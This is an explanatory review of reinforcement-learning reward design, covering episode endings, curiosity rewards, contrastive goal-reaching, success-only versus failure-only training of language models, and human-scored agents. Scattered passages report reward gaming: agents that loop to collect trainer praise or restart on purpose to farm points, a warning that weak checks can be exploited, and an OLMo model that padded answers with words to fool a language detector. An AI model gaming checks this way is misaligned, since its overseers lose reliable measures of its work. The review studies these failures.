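If the designer removes the penalty without replacing it, every return is zero and the agent has nothing to learn. The end-of-episode signal doesn't help, because the terminal state's value of zero is no lower than any other state's. An agent whose value estimates start above zero might avoid falling for a while, since a fall is the only step with an update target of exactly zero. But with further training, all its estimates shrink to zero.

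In the last version, the algorithm ignores the end of the episode and adds the value of the next attempt's first state. The agent then receives 1 on every step forever, so every state has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Falling does not reduce the return, because the pole is upright again a step later and the reward is the same throughout. A programmer can accidentally create this version by bootstrapping from the observation that follows an automatic restart.

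### Restarts as ordinary steps

A penalty for falling still works when values carry over past each fall. With a reward of −1 for each fall, an agent that falls every 10 steps has a return of −9.6, and one that falls every 100 steps has a return of −0.58.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) trained agents this way on simulated robots and Atari games. It removed the time limits and treated each restart as an ordinary step. The penalty was 10 when a robot fell or flipped over, and 1 when a game-playing agent lost a life. The resulting policies restarted more often than policies from the usual episodic training but earned higher rewards, so they did better when tested in these continuing tasks. Raising the penalty made restarts rarer and sometimes increased the total reward.

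The designer of a continuing task can therefore choose how much reward the agent loses by failing. In an episodic task, failure ends the episode, so the agent also loses all the rewards it would have collected afterwards, even if the designer wants a smaller loss.

Restarts also make learning easier, apart from any effect on the objective. The same algorithms performed much worse in tasks without them. One simulated humanoid, meant to stand up, spent long periods stuck in a small range of poor positions until random restarts, with a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step, moved it out of them. In another task, the angle of a simulated swimmer's front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, in the first million steps, so the agent kept receiving values it had never seen. When the researchers recorded angles within a single turn, without changing the physics of the task, three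 of the four algorithms improved several-fold.

In a continuing task, adding the same number to every reward does not change the best policy, but it can interfere with learning. Wan and colleagues found that all the algorithms they tested did poorly when the rewards shared such an offset, probably because a neural network then has to detect small differences between very large values. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward made the algorithms insensitive to the offset.

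### What an end signal reveals

If the reward is the same on every step, the agent can learn about the task only from when the episode ends. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, warn that this end-of-episode signal can leak information about the true reward. Their example is the Atari game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A reward of +1 for every step the agent is alive, and 0 for dying, is enough to produce a high score, because an agent that keeps the ball in play also breaks bricks. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed variable-length episodes from its experiments for the same reason.

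Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) measured how much an agent can learn from the end-of-episode signal in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*. Their "do not die" agent received this signal and a small constant reward, but never the game's score. On a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100, it averaged 58 across 47 Atari games and reached human level in eight. Its median was only 0.7, and it beat random play in 26 games. Staying alive is therefore close to the whole task in a few games but nearly useless in many others. A researcher who reports only the average could mistake the effect of the end-of-episode signal for successful learning without rewards.

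### Curiosity as a reward

To study learning without this leak, Burda and colleagues removed both the score and the end signal. Their agents received only an *intrinsic reward*, which an agent computes for itself. In this case it was *curiosity*, a reward for events that the agent fails to predict. The algorithm computes it in five steps:

1. A neural network converts the current observation into a list of numbers, called features.
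2. The agent acts, and a second network uses the observation and the action to predict the features of the next observation.
3. The environment returns the next observation, and the first network computes its actual features.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.
5. The second network trains on this step, so that its next prediction is better.

Suppose the prediction for two features is (0.2, 0.5) and the actual values are (0.6, 0.2). The reward is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If training halves both errors, the same step gives a reward of 0.0625. Familiar events gradually lose their reward, so the agent has to look for new ones.

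The choice of features matters, because some prediction errors aren't interesting. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small visual details made up most of the error. Features from a network with fixed random weights did surprisingly well, and because they never change during training, the reward is more stable. Another approach trains the features by predicting which action led from one observation to the next, so that they capture what the agent can affect. In *Super Mario Bros.*, these learned features transferred better than the random ones to a new level with a different colour scheme.

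### Games without a score or an ending

The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The researchers used the game scores only to evaluate the agents. Curious agents with learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although no signal distinguished death from other events. In Breakout, each brick that disappears makes the pattern of the wall more complicated and the ball's behaviour harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so dying leads to a stretch of low reward. Unlike a constant reward, curiosity discourages dying even without an end signal, as long as the start of the game is more predictable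 than the place where the agent died.

A simulated four-legged robot also began to walk. A curious agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel. When curious agents played both sides of two-player Pong, the rallies became so long that the game's emulator broke down and began to cycle through random background colours.

In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures to inefficient exploration or to scores that have little to do with exploring. They suggest that curiosity works well in many games because designers arrange them so that players who seek out new things also make progress. If so, the results may not carry over to environments that aren't designed this way.

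Beating random play is also a low standard. In the comparison by Hansen and colleagues, the curious agents had median scores of only 7 to 8 and reached human level in five or six games. They were more consistent than the "do not die" agent, but their average scores of 25 to 29 were about half of its 58. The comparison is inexact because the two kinds of agent used different learning algorithms.

If researchers leave the end signal in place, it can determine what a curious agent learns first. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated humanoid whose episodes ended whenever it was about to fall. The curiosity reward was never negative, so longer episodes gave the agent more chances to collect it. The humanoid spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance before it began to stumble forwards and backwards.

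Curiosity also gives an agent little reason to keep a skill it has mastered. In the same study, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up cubes, then moved on to carrying them out of its workspace and balancing them on their edges. Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training so that later agents could reuse such skills. These copies helped agents learn a new task about as much as a hand-designed sequence of practice tasks did.

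### The noisy television

A curious agent can also get stuck on events that are impossible to predict. For example, a television might change to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. If one feature of the picture is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the best prediction is 0, and the squared error is 1 every time. The agent therefore keeps getting the same reward from the television, while the rewards from the rest of the environment shrink as it learns.

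Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of +1 in the last room. An agent with only that reward never found the goal, but an agent that also had curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Putting a television in the maze slowed learning drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training. A weak prediction model, or information hidden from the agent, can have the same effect even when nothing in the environment is truly random.

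In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) address the problem by changing what the agent has to predict. They use two networks that receive the same observation. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output. The reward is the second network's error, which tends to be large for observations unlike those it has trained on.

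The second network has to learn one fixed output for each picture, not predict what happens next. A television with a limited number of channels therefore stops being rewarding once the network has learned the outputs for all its pictures.

### Curiosity that outlasts the game

An agent might receive both a curiosity reward and a game score. Burda and colleagues treat the score as episodic but let the curiosity rewards continue after "game over". They give the example of a player, Alice, who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she has to replay the familiar part of the game, but she can still discover new things afterwards. If an agent's curiosity rewards were episodic, it would count a failure as the loss of all future discoveries and could become too cautious.

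For example, suppose an agent gets a curiosity reward of 1 per step in new areas. After a game over, it spends 50 steps in familiar areas, earning 0.1 per step, before it reaches new ones again. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 100 if the agent stays alive and about 64 if it starts again, so dying reduces the return by about 36. With an end signal, dying would reduce it by the full 100.

The score can't carry over from one game to the next, because the agent could then profit from deliberate restarts. Suppose a game offers one point 20 steps from the start and then one every 100 steps. With carry-over, an agent could collect the first point, die on purpose and repeat this forever, earning points about five times as fast as by playing on. If only points from the current game count, this loop is worth only one point.

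To combine the two, the algorithm learns separate estimates for the value of future score and the value of future curiosity, then adds them:

V = V_score + V_curiosity

This is possible because the return is a sum, so the rewards from each source can be summed separately. The two sums can have different discount factors.

The researchers tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Agents trained with only the curiosity reward explored more rooms and earned more points when that reward carried over between games. One of these agents found 21 rooms. When the researchers also rewarded agents for the game score, carrying the curiosity reward over still increased the number of rooms found but made little difference to the average score. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level.

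### Learning which states follow which

More recent methods learn from the order of events instead of predicting the next observation. In *contrastive learning*, the algorithm takes a state and action from a recorded episode and a state that came later in the same episode. It mixes this later state with states from other episodes and trains a network to give the later state the highest score. The states from other episodes serve as negative examples, which language models trained only on successful answers lack.

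After training, the score estimates how much more likely a state is to follow this action than to follow an average one. If a state makes up 1% of all later states but 10% of those that follow this action, the score approaches the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, use this score to create a curiosity reward. The agent receives a higher reward when the score for the later state is low, meaning that the action gave little information about what would follow. Random noise doesn't help the network match states to their futures, so training doesn't push the network to represent it. In the noisy-television test, the noise had no effect on the agent's performance.

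Mohamed and colleagues' method covered more of the environment than random network distillation and an earlier form of curiosity in two simulated mazes and a robot-arm task. In one maze, a simulated humanoid learned to jump over the wall. Compared with a newer method that rewards distance from previously visited states, theirs did better in the humanoid maze and a survival game, about equally well in another maze and worse with the robot arm.

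### Reaching a goal without a reward

An agent can also use contrastive scores to pursue a goal, by choosing the action with the highest score for the goal state. The designer supplies an example of that state instead of a reward function. In theory, the agent maximises the discounted share of time it spends in the goal state, which is equivalent to maximising a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. But it never receives this reward, and it can still learn which states follow which from episodes that don't reach the goal.

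If the agent in the corridor stays wherever its episode ends, walking straight to the goal scores γ⁴ ≈ 0.96, and falling into the pit scores 0 because the agent can never reach the goal afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the pit even though nobody has labelled it as a failure. However, wandering forever also scores 0, so a harmless failure gets the same score as a disastrous one, whereas the robot's owner would want the pit to score lower than wandering.

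*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) tested an extreme version in which the agent always pursues one difficult goal. The agent controlled a simulated robot arm and was given an observation of the finished task, such as a block in the correct bin, but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of any of the three tasks. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes when putting a lid on a box, 9,329 when moving the block and 15,895 when inserting a peg into a hole.

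Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and finally to pick it up. It outperformed a version that practised on easier goals chosen by people. The researchers had expected the method to fail, because an agent that has never reached the goal has no sound basis for estimating which actions lead to it.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. The network represents each state as a list of numbers, and the agent acts as if rewarded for being in states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all states have such representations. As the agent visits states without reaching the goal, training makes their representations less similar to the goal's, so the agent moves on to states whose representations are still similar. Once it finds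 the goal, the similarity rises along the successful path, so the agent follows that path again.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by changing the representations directly. When they gave one patch of a maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often detoured to the patch, even in episodes when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room during both training and testing and found another way to the goal. A designer might therefore be able to mark a dangerous area without a penalty or an episode ending, but would still have to know which area is dangerous. They describe these safety experiments as preliminary.

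### Larger networks and harder tasks

Reinforcement learning agents usually have networks of only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. Deeper networks performed 2 to 5 times as well as four-layer ones in robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times as well in some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in sudden jumps. With four layers, a simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, while with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze, a humanoid with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall.

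Part of the improvement came from better exploration. The researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, collected by a third network. When the third network was deep, the deep learner learned much more than the shallow one, but when it was shallow, both did poorly. Deeper networks require more computation and brought little benefit when agents learned only from existing recordings.

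Goal-reaching can now compete with hand-designed rewards on some tasks. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) found that a contrastive agent did as well as or better than a standard algorithm given frequent, hand-designed rewards on 12 of 18 tasks. Overall, the contrastive agent matched or beat the standard algorithm where agents chose from a fixed list of actions, but fell behind where they controlled continuous quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints.

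The contrastive method's advantage grew with difficulty in a grid puzzle where several agents have to connect to their targets. On the smallest grid, with three agents, both methods succeeded about 91% of the time. On the largest, with 23 agents, the contrastive method succeeded 10.7% of the time and the reward-based one 0.6%. Osman and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping accumulates more errors over longer paths, whereas the contrastive method learns directly from the states that each episode reached.

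The designer still has to choose how to describe the goal. The researchers trained agents on two tasks with seven plausible reward functions and seven descriptions of the goal. Performance varied far more between the rewards than between the goals, even though some of the goal descriptions were much less detailed than the default. That difference depends on which rewards and goals the researchers considered plausible, but it suggests that the designer's exact choices affect performance less when they describe the desired end state than when they reward each step towards it.

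## Training language models on successes only or failures only

The curious and goal-reaching agents learned to avoid failure without anyone labelling it. Language models are usually trained with both outcomes labelled, so that correct answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Several research groups have trained models on only the successes or only the failures to see what each does alone, and their results partly conflict.

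### One reward for a whole answer

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes writing an answer as an episode. The state is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The episode ends when the answer is complete. A *verifiable reward* is a single number from an automatic check of the whole answer, such as comparing its final line with the known solution. Where no such check exists, developers often use a reward model learned from people's preferences.

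Most of this training uses a *policy gradient* method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. After the model writes an answer y to a question x and receives a reward r, its parameters θ change by

Δθ = η(r − b)∇log π(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gave to the answer, and the gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which its logarithm rises fastest. The step size is η, and b is a *baseline*. The update makes the answer more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below b. It weights every token in the answer equally, so it treats even a sound step as a failure if the answer ends badly.

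Adding a constant to every reward, or subtracting a fixed baseline, does not change the average update. The gradients of all possible answers' log-probabilities, weighted by the answers' probabilities, add up to zero because the probabilities always total 1. The average update stays the same even when answers differ in length, because each answer receives the constant only once.

### How a missing penalty becomes a negative signal

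Suppose the check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a baseline, wrong answers cause no update. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward, the baseline, from each answer's reward. The results are called *advantages*. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

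According to *F-GRPO* (2026), wrong answers typically receive either 0 or −1. The choice makes no difference under GRPO, because it divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With −1, the average is −0.5 and the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5, twice as large as with 0. The standard deviation doubles too, so both versions give about +1.73 and −0.58 after the division.

If all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training collections. Only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers.

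The researchers also tried to use the remaining problems, both easy and hard. On easy problems, an extra reward for shorter correct answers reduced the average answer length by about a quarter with little loss of accuracy. On hard problems, they replaced some of the failed answers with correct solutions from a larger model, but this worked no better than continuing the ordinary training.

### One update on three answers

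Suppose a model chooses among three complete answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It gives each answer a score, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to get the probabilities. If the model writes an answer whose advantage is a, a standard identity used in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives the changes in score:

- the answer it wrote, with probability p: ηa(1 − p)
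- every other answer k, with probability p_k: −ηa × p_k

Reinforcing A therefore raises A's score and lowers the other two. Penalising A raises the other scores in proportion to those answers' existing probabilities, so B's score rises three times as much as C's. The table gives the new probabilities for a step size of 0.5 and advantages of +1 or −1.

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
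| reinforce A | 0.675 | 0.238 | 0.088 |
| penalise A | 0.520 | 0.369 | 0.111 |
| reinforce C | 0.517 | 0.300 | 0.182 |
| penalise C | 0.663 | 0.285 | 0.052 |

The probabilities shift less evenly than the scores. When A is the mistake, B gains about six times as much probability as C. When C is the mistake, B loses probability as well, and A gains everything that the other two lose. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive a formula for small steps that explains this:

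Δp_k = ηa × p_k(S − p − p_k)

where S is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.46. B and C have a combined probability of only 0.4, which is less than S, so B moves in the same direction as C. Penalising a likely mistake thus spreads probability out, while penalising an unlikely one concentrates it on the favourite.

Now suppose that only B is correct, and that in a group of eight the model writes A five times, B twice and C once. Leaving out the step size, the scores change by these totals:

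| Training signal | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| successes only, +1 each | −1.2 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| failures only, −1 each | −1.4 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| both, minus the group average | −1.25 | +1.5 | −0.25 |

The rows are similar because the probabilities of being right and being wrong add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. Averaged over many groups, training on successes only and training on failures only would change the scores by exactly the same amounts.

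The differences come from chance and from answers that don't appear in the group. If A and B are both correct and the model no longer writes C, failure-only training stops because there are no failures left. Success-only training continues, and each time the model writes A, B becomes less likely. The average change is zero, but over many updates one correct answer can replace the other by chance. Subtracting the group's average reward prevents this, because when all eight answers are correct, each has an advantage of zero.

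In this simple model, subtracting the group's average reward also leaves the score of any answer missing from the group unchanged, because the advantages sum to zero. Without this subtraction, training only on successes lowers the scores of all missing answers, including correct ones, and training only on failures raises them all, including nonsensical ones.

### Successes only, failures only and both

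Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, with eight answers per problem. One version learned only from correct answers, each with a reward of +1, and another only from wrong answers, each with a reward of −1. The researchers had to switch off the software's normalisation, because subtracting the average from identical rewards would have made them all zero. For comparison, they trained models with GRPO and with PPO, an older policy gradient method, both of which use all the answers.

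They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With many attempts, this share depends on the variety of the model's answers as well as their accuracy. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 10% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256, while a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% in both cases.

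The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already had extensive training in mathematics. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems, and the headings show the numbers of attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 | AIME, 256 | AMC, 1 | AMC, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
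| failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| both, successes × 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Training on failures alone improved first-attempt accuracy almost as much as training on both successes and failures, although the model never received a reward for a correct answer. With 256 attempts, this model also matched or beat the original. Training on successes alone improved first-attempt accuracy too, but with 256 attempts the resulting model fell below the original on all three benchmarks. The AIME figures are the least certain because the set has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

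Zhu and colleagues also tracked *entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Entropy stayed close to its original level when they trained on failures only, fell quickly when they trained on successes only, and ended up in between when they used both.

Their other model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode for reasoning at length before answering, but they trained it with this mode switched off. With one attempt per problem, it scored 94.0% on MATH after failure-only training and 93.9% after GRPO, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode switched on. Success-only training did not improve the model and made its results on MATH and AMC23 clearly worse. The model already had the ability, so penalties only had to make its bad answers less likely. Penalties may not be enough for a model that rarely produces a good answer.

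### Results with other starting models

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three starting models. For the version trained on both successes and failures, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, specialised in mathematics | improved | improved | improved most |
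| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model | learned to guess answers without reasoning | produced garbled text and made no steady progress | improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained on another model's reasoning | got worse | got worse | improved |

Even on the mathematics model, failure-only training only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. Tang and colleagues conclude that the earlier result holds for certain models and that training needs both successes and failures. They did confirm that successes reduce entropy and failures maintain it. Answers also became shorter with success-only training and longer with failure-only training. When they varied the weights on successes and failures for the mathematics model, the ratio of the weights mattered more than their size, and validation results were best when a success counted half as much as a failure.

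Mu and colleagues got better results from one-sided training on two distilled models, including the same 7B model. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, the average on four tests unlike the training problems, and the average on competition problems with distracting text added to the prompt.

| Training | 1.5B: AIME | 1.5B: other tests | 1.5B: distraction | 7B: AIME | 7B: other tests | 7B: distraction |
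|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.8% | 41.3% | 38.5% | 55.3% | 59.8% | 42.6% |
| successes only | 34.0% | 44.1% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 61.3% | 42.7% |
| failures only | 35.0% | 46.1% | 45.4% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 45.6% |
| both | 36.4% | 44.9% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 64.7% | 44.4% |

The smaller model also went through three longer stages of training. It averaged 49.0% over ten tests when trained only on failures throughout, and 47.5% when trained on both successes and failures. Training on failures alone for two stages and on both in the third gave 49.6%.

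All three studies found that models trained on failures did better on new problems than models trained on successes, at least when the models had several attempts. Their results differ on whether training on failures alone is enough. Two of the studies used the same 7B model, so the starting model can't fully explain this difference.

The baseline is a likely cause. Mu and colleagues calculated GRPO's advantages first and then discarded either the right or the wrong answers. A wrong answer therefore carried little weight on a problem the model rarely solved, and none if the whole group failed. Tang and colleagues used Zhu and colleagues' objective, which counts every wrong answer in full, so problems the model cannot solve produce the most penalties. Tang and colleagues also made 16 updates from each batch of answers, where Zhu and colleagues made four, so many of their updates used answers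 from an outdated policy.

### Checks that can reject but not confirm

Some checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. A program that passes two tests, for example, may still contain errors. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems with about two public tests each, 20.7% of the programs that passed were wrong. On a harder set called TACO, the figure was 64.5%. For logic puzzles, where the check covered only the format and the permitted values, it was 73%. Rewarding every pass would reinforce these errors and could teach a model to exploit the check.

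Their method penalises rejected answers and never reinforces accepted ones. It multiplies each penalty by the share of answers in the group that passed, so the weight is 0.25 with two passes in eight and zero with none. These weights equal the sizes of GRPO's negative advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The penalty also shrinks as an answer becomes less likely than it was under the original model. With the paper's settings, it halves once the whole answer is about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times less likely. For an answer with thousands of tokens, that is a small change per token.

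The table compares methods for training Qwen3-4B on CodeContests with only the public tests. The last column is the average score on three other sets of programming problems.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts | Other sets, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| both (GRPO) | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% | 23.3% |
| both, successes × 0.1 | 22.4% | 47.6% | 63.6% | 27.7% |
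| failures only, weighted | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% | 29.5% |

GRPO would work much better on these problems for a user who wants one answer, but the failure-only method would work better for someone who can generate hundreds of programs and test them properly. The failure-only method solved 160 of the 239 problems in 512 attempts, compared with 122 for the original model. In the main comparison, the models were trained and tested on the same problems, though training did not use the full tests. GRPO's gains disappeared on the other problem sets, but the failure-only method's gains remained.

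In a separate comparison, models trained on TACO with the weighted penalties averaged 41.4% on unfamiliar programming problems, compared with 38.7% for models trained with plain ones. But the method needs a check that catches many errors. For mathematics, Xu and colleagues asked the same model to look for mistakes in its own solutions, and it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. With that check, the method did about as well as GRPO.

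A check can also be reliable when it accepts an answer but not when it rejects one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which the check rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. Failure-only training would have penalised those correct answers. Ordinary training was delayed but still worked, because the few answers the check accepted were right. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

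### When penalties alone stop working

Failure-only training tends to break down if it continues long enough. Zhu and colleagues saw a noticeable decline after hundreds of updates, but not when they also trained on successes at a tenth of the normal weight. Xu and colleagues trained for at most 150 steps, monitored the entropy and kept the last model saved before it began to diverge.

YSS and colleagues found the same pattern with SmolLM3-3B, a small model from a different family, which learned quickly from failures alone and then collapsed. They traced the problem by training on one kind of token at a time. Penalising likely tokens soon made the model produce random text. Penalising unlikely tokens often helped at first, but the model later became overconfident and repetitive. These two failures correspond to penalising A and penalising C in the example with three answers.

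Other researchers call the second problem the *squeezing effect*. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the most efficient way to make an unlikely answer even less likely is to raise the score of the most likely answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple classifier rather than a language model. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that penalties can therefore make rare but valid lines of reasoning even rarer, which is the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues observed. Both can be right, because a model's early mistakes are often likely answers, and penalising likely answers preserves variety.

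Penalties also push a model away from what it has done without showing it what to do instead. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of policies, training can settle at a stable point if it uses only positive feedback, or more positive feedback than negative.

Success-only training doesn't always reduce variety either. YSS and colleagues kept GRPO's group average but discarded every answer with a negative advantage. If a model solves a problem with probability q, this multiplies the average update by about 1 − q, so the updates shrink as the model masters the problem. Across three model families, the method stayed stable and generally matched or outperformed methods that used both kinds of answer. On two sets of questions that required searching for information, it did best both when the model had one attempt and when it had many.

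This method's results were less consistent elsewhere. After training on another set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% on AIME 2025 with it and 45.1% with GRPO. Mu and colleagues' 7B model got worse on AIME 2024 when it learned only from successes, even with a group average. How answers are weighted by length also matters. An older success-only method gave every correct answer the same total weight, so each token in a short answer counted for more, and the model eventually wrote little except the final answer.

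## Learning from human scores, demonstrations and stops

Many tasks have no automatic check for success, and people who can recognise a good result often can't write a reward function for it. They can still score the agent while it works, demonstrate the task, or stop the agent when it goes wrong. The learning algorithm has to turn this feedback into rewards, and what the agent learns from those rewards also depends on the rule for ending episodes.

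### Scores from a trainer

In TAMER, a framework Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve (+1) or another to disapprove (−1). People take a moment to react, so the algorithm divides each score among the agent's recent actions, according to how likely each was to have prompted it. It then fits a function that predicts the person's score for any action in any state. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score, which amounts to learning with γ = 0.

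Knox and Stone found that other projects of this kind had also used low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, a pattern nobody had pointed out or explained. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight.

A short-sighted agent is easy to train but needs a lot of supervision, because the trainer has to teach every move. A far-sighted agent could in principle learn where the goal is from a few scores, then find its own way there. This is difficult in practice because people are generous with reward. In data from two earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game of Tetris gave more positive than negative reward.

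Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal returns 3.9, but stepping back and forth for ever returns 25.4. An extra 10 for reaching the goal would raise the return for walking straight there to only 13.6. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward, like this one, a *positive circuit*. Without discounting, its return is infinite, so no finite reward for finishing can make reaching the goal the better choice.

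The agent's choice beside the goal shows how γ matters. It can finish now for a reward of 1, or step away, step back and then finish. If a step away scores −x, the detour is better when

−x + γ + γ² > 1

For x = 0.5, this happens when γ is above about 0.82. If the trainer criticised each wrong step as strongly as they praised each right one, x would be 1 and the detour would never increase the agent's return.

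### Far-sighted agents in mountain car

Knox and Stone studied the problem on *mountain car*, a standard exercise in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. They trained new agents with different discount factors on 19 reward models, each fitted to one person's scores in an earlier TAMER experiment. Each agent had 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

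With γ = 1, none of the 19 models produced an agent that got the car to the top within the limit in the last 500 episodes. With γ = 0.99, only one did. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each went round in a loop. Some had performed well at first and got worse as they learned to collect more reward. For every model, the agent with γ = 1 ended up with more predicted human reward per episode than the agent with γ = 0, so poor optimisation didn't cause the failures.

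However, the trainers had originally taught agents with a discount factor of γ = 0, and people may adapt their scores to the agent they are training. Knox and Stone therefore ran new studies in which each person trained an agent live at the discount factor being tested.

### Turning the goal into a new start

The new task was a grid of 30 cells, with a shortest path of 19 steps. Volunteers recruited online had to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible. The agent recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step, so it acted almost optimally for the scores it had received so far.

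Among 42 trainers, success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. Most trainers whose agents had γ at 0.99 or above adapted by giving more negative than positive reward. One trainer, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key worked. Despite this, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive circuit.

The researchers then made the task continuing by treating the robot's return from the goal to the start as an ordinary step, so that finishing no longer cut the agent off from further praise. In the corridor, an agent that always walks right would receive 1 on every step forever, for a return of 100, compared with 25.4 for going back and forth.

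With this change, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the highest rate of full success was at 0.99. The far-sighted agents could also do more than repeat a learned sequence of moves. Knox and Stone tested agents that had mastered the task by putting an obstacle on the best path. Nine of the 19 with γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. In another test, 18 of those 19 agents reached the goal from all ten cells off the usual path. These agents may have done better partly because they had visited more of the grid in training.

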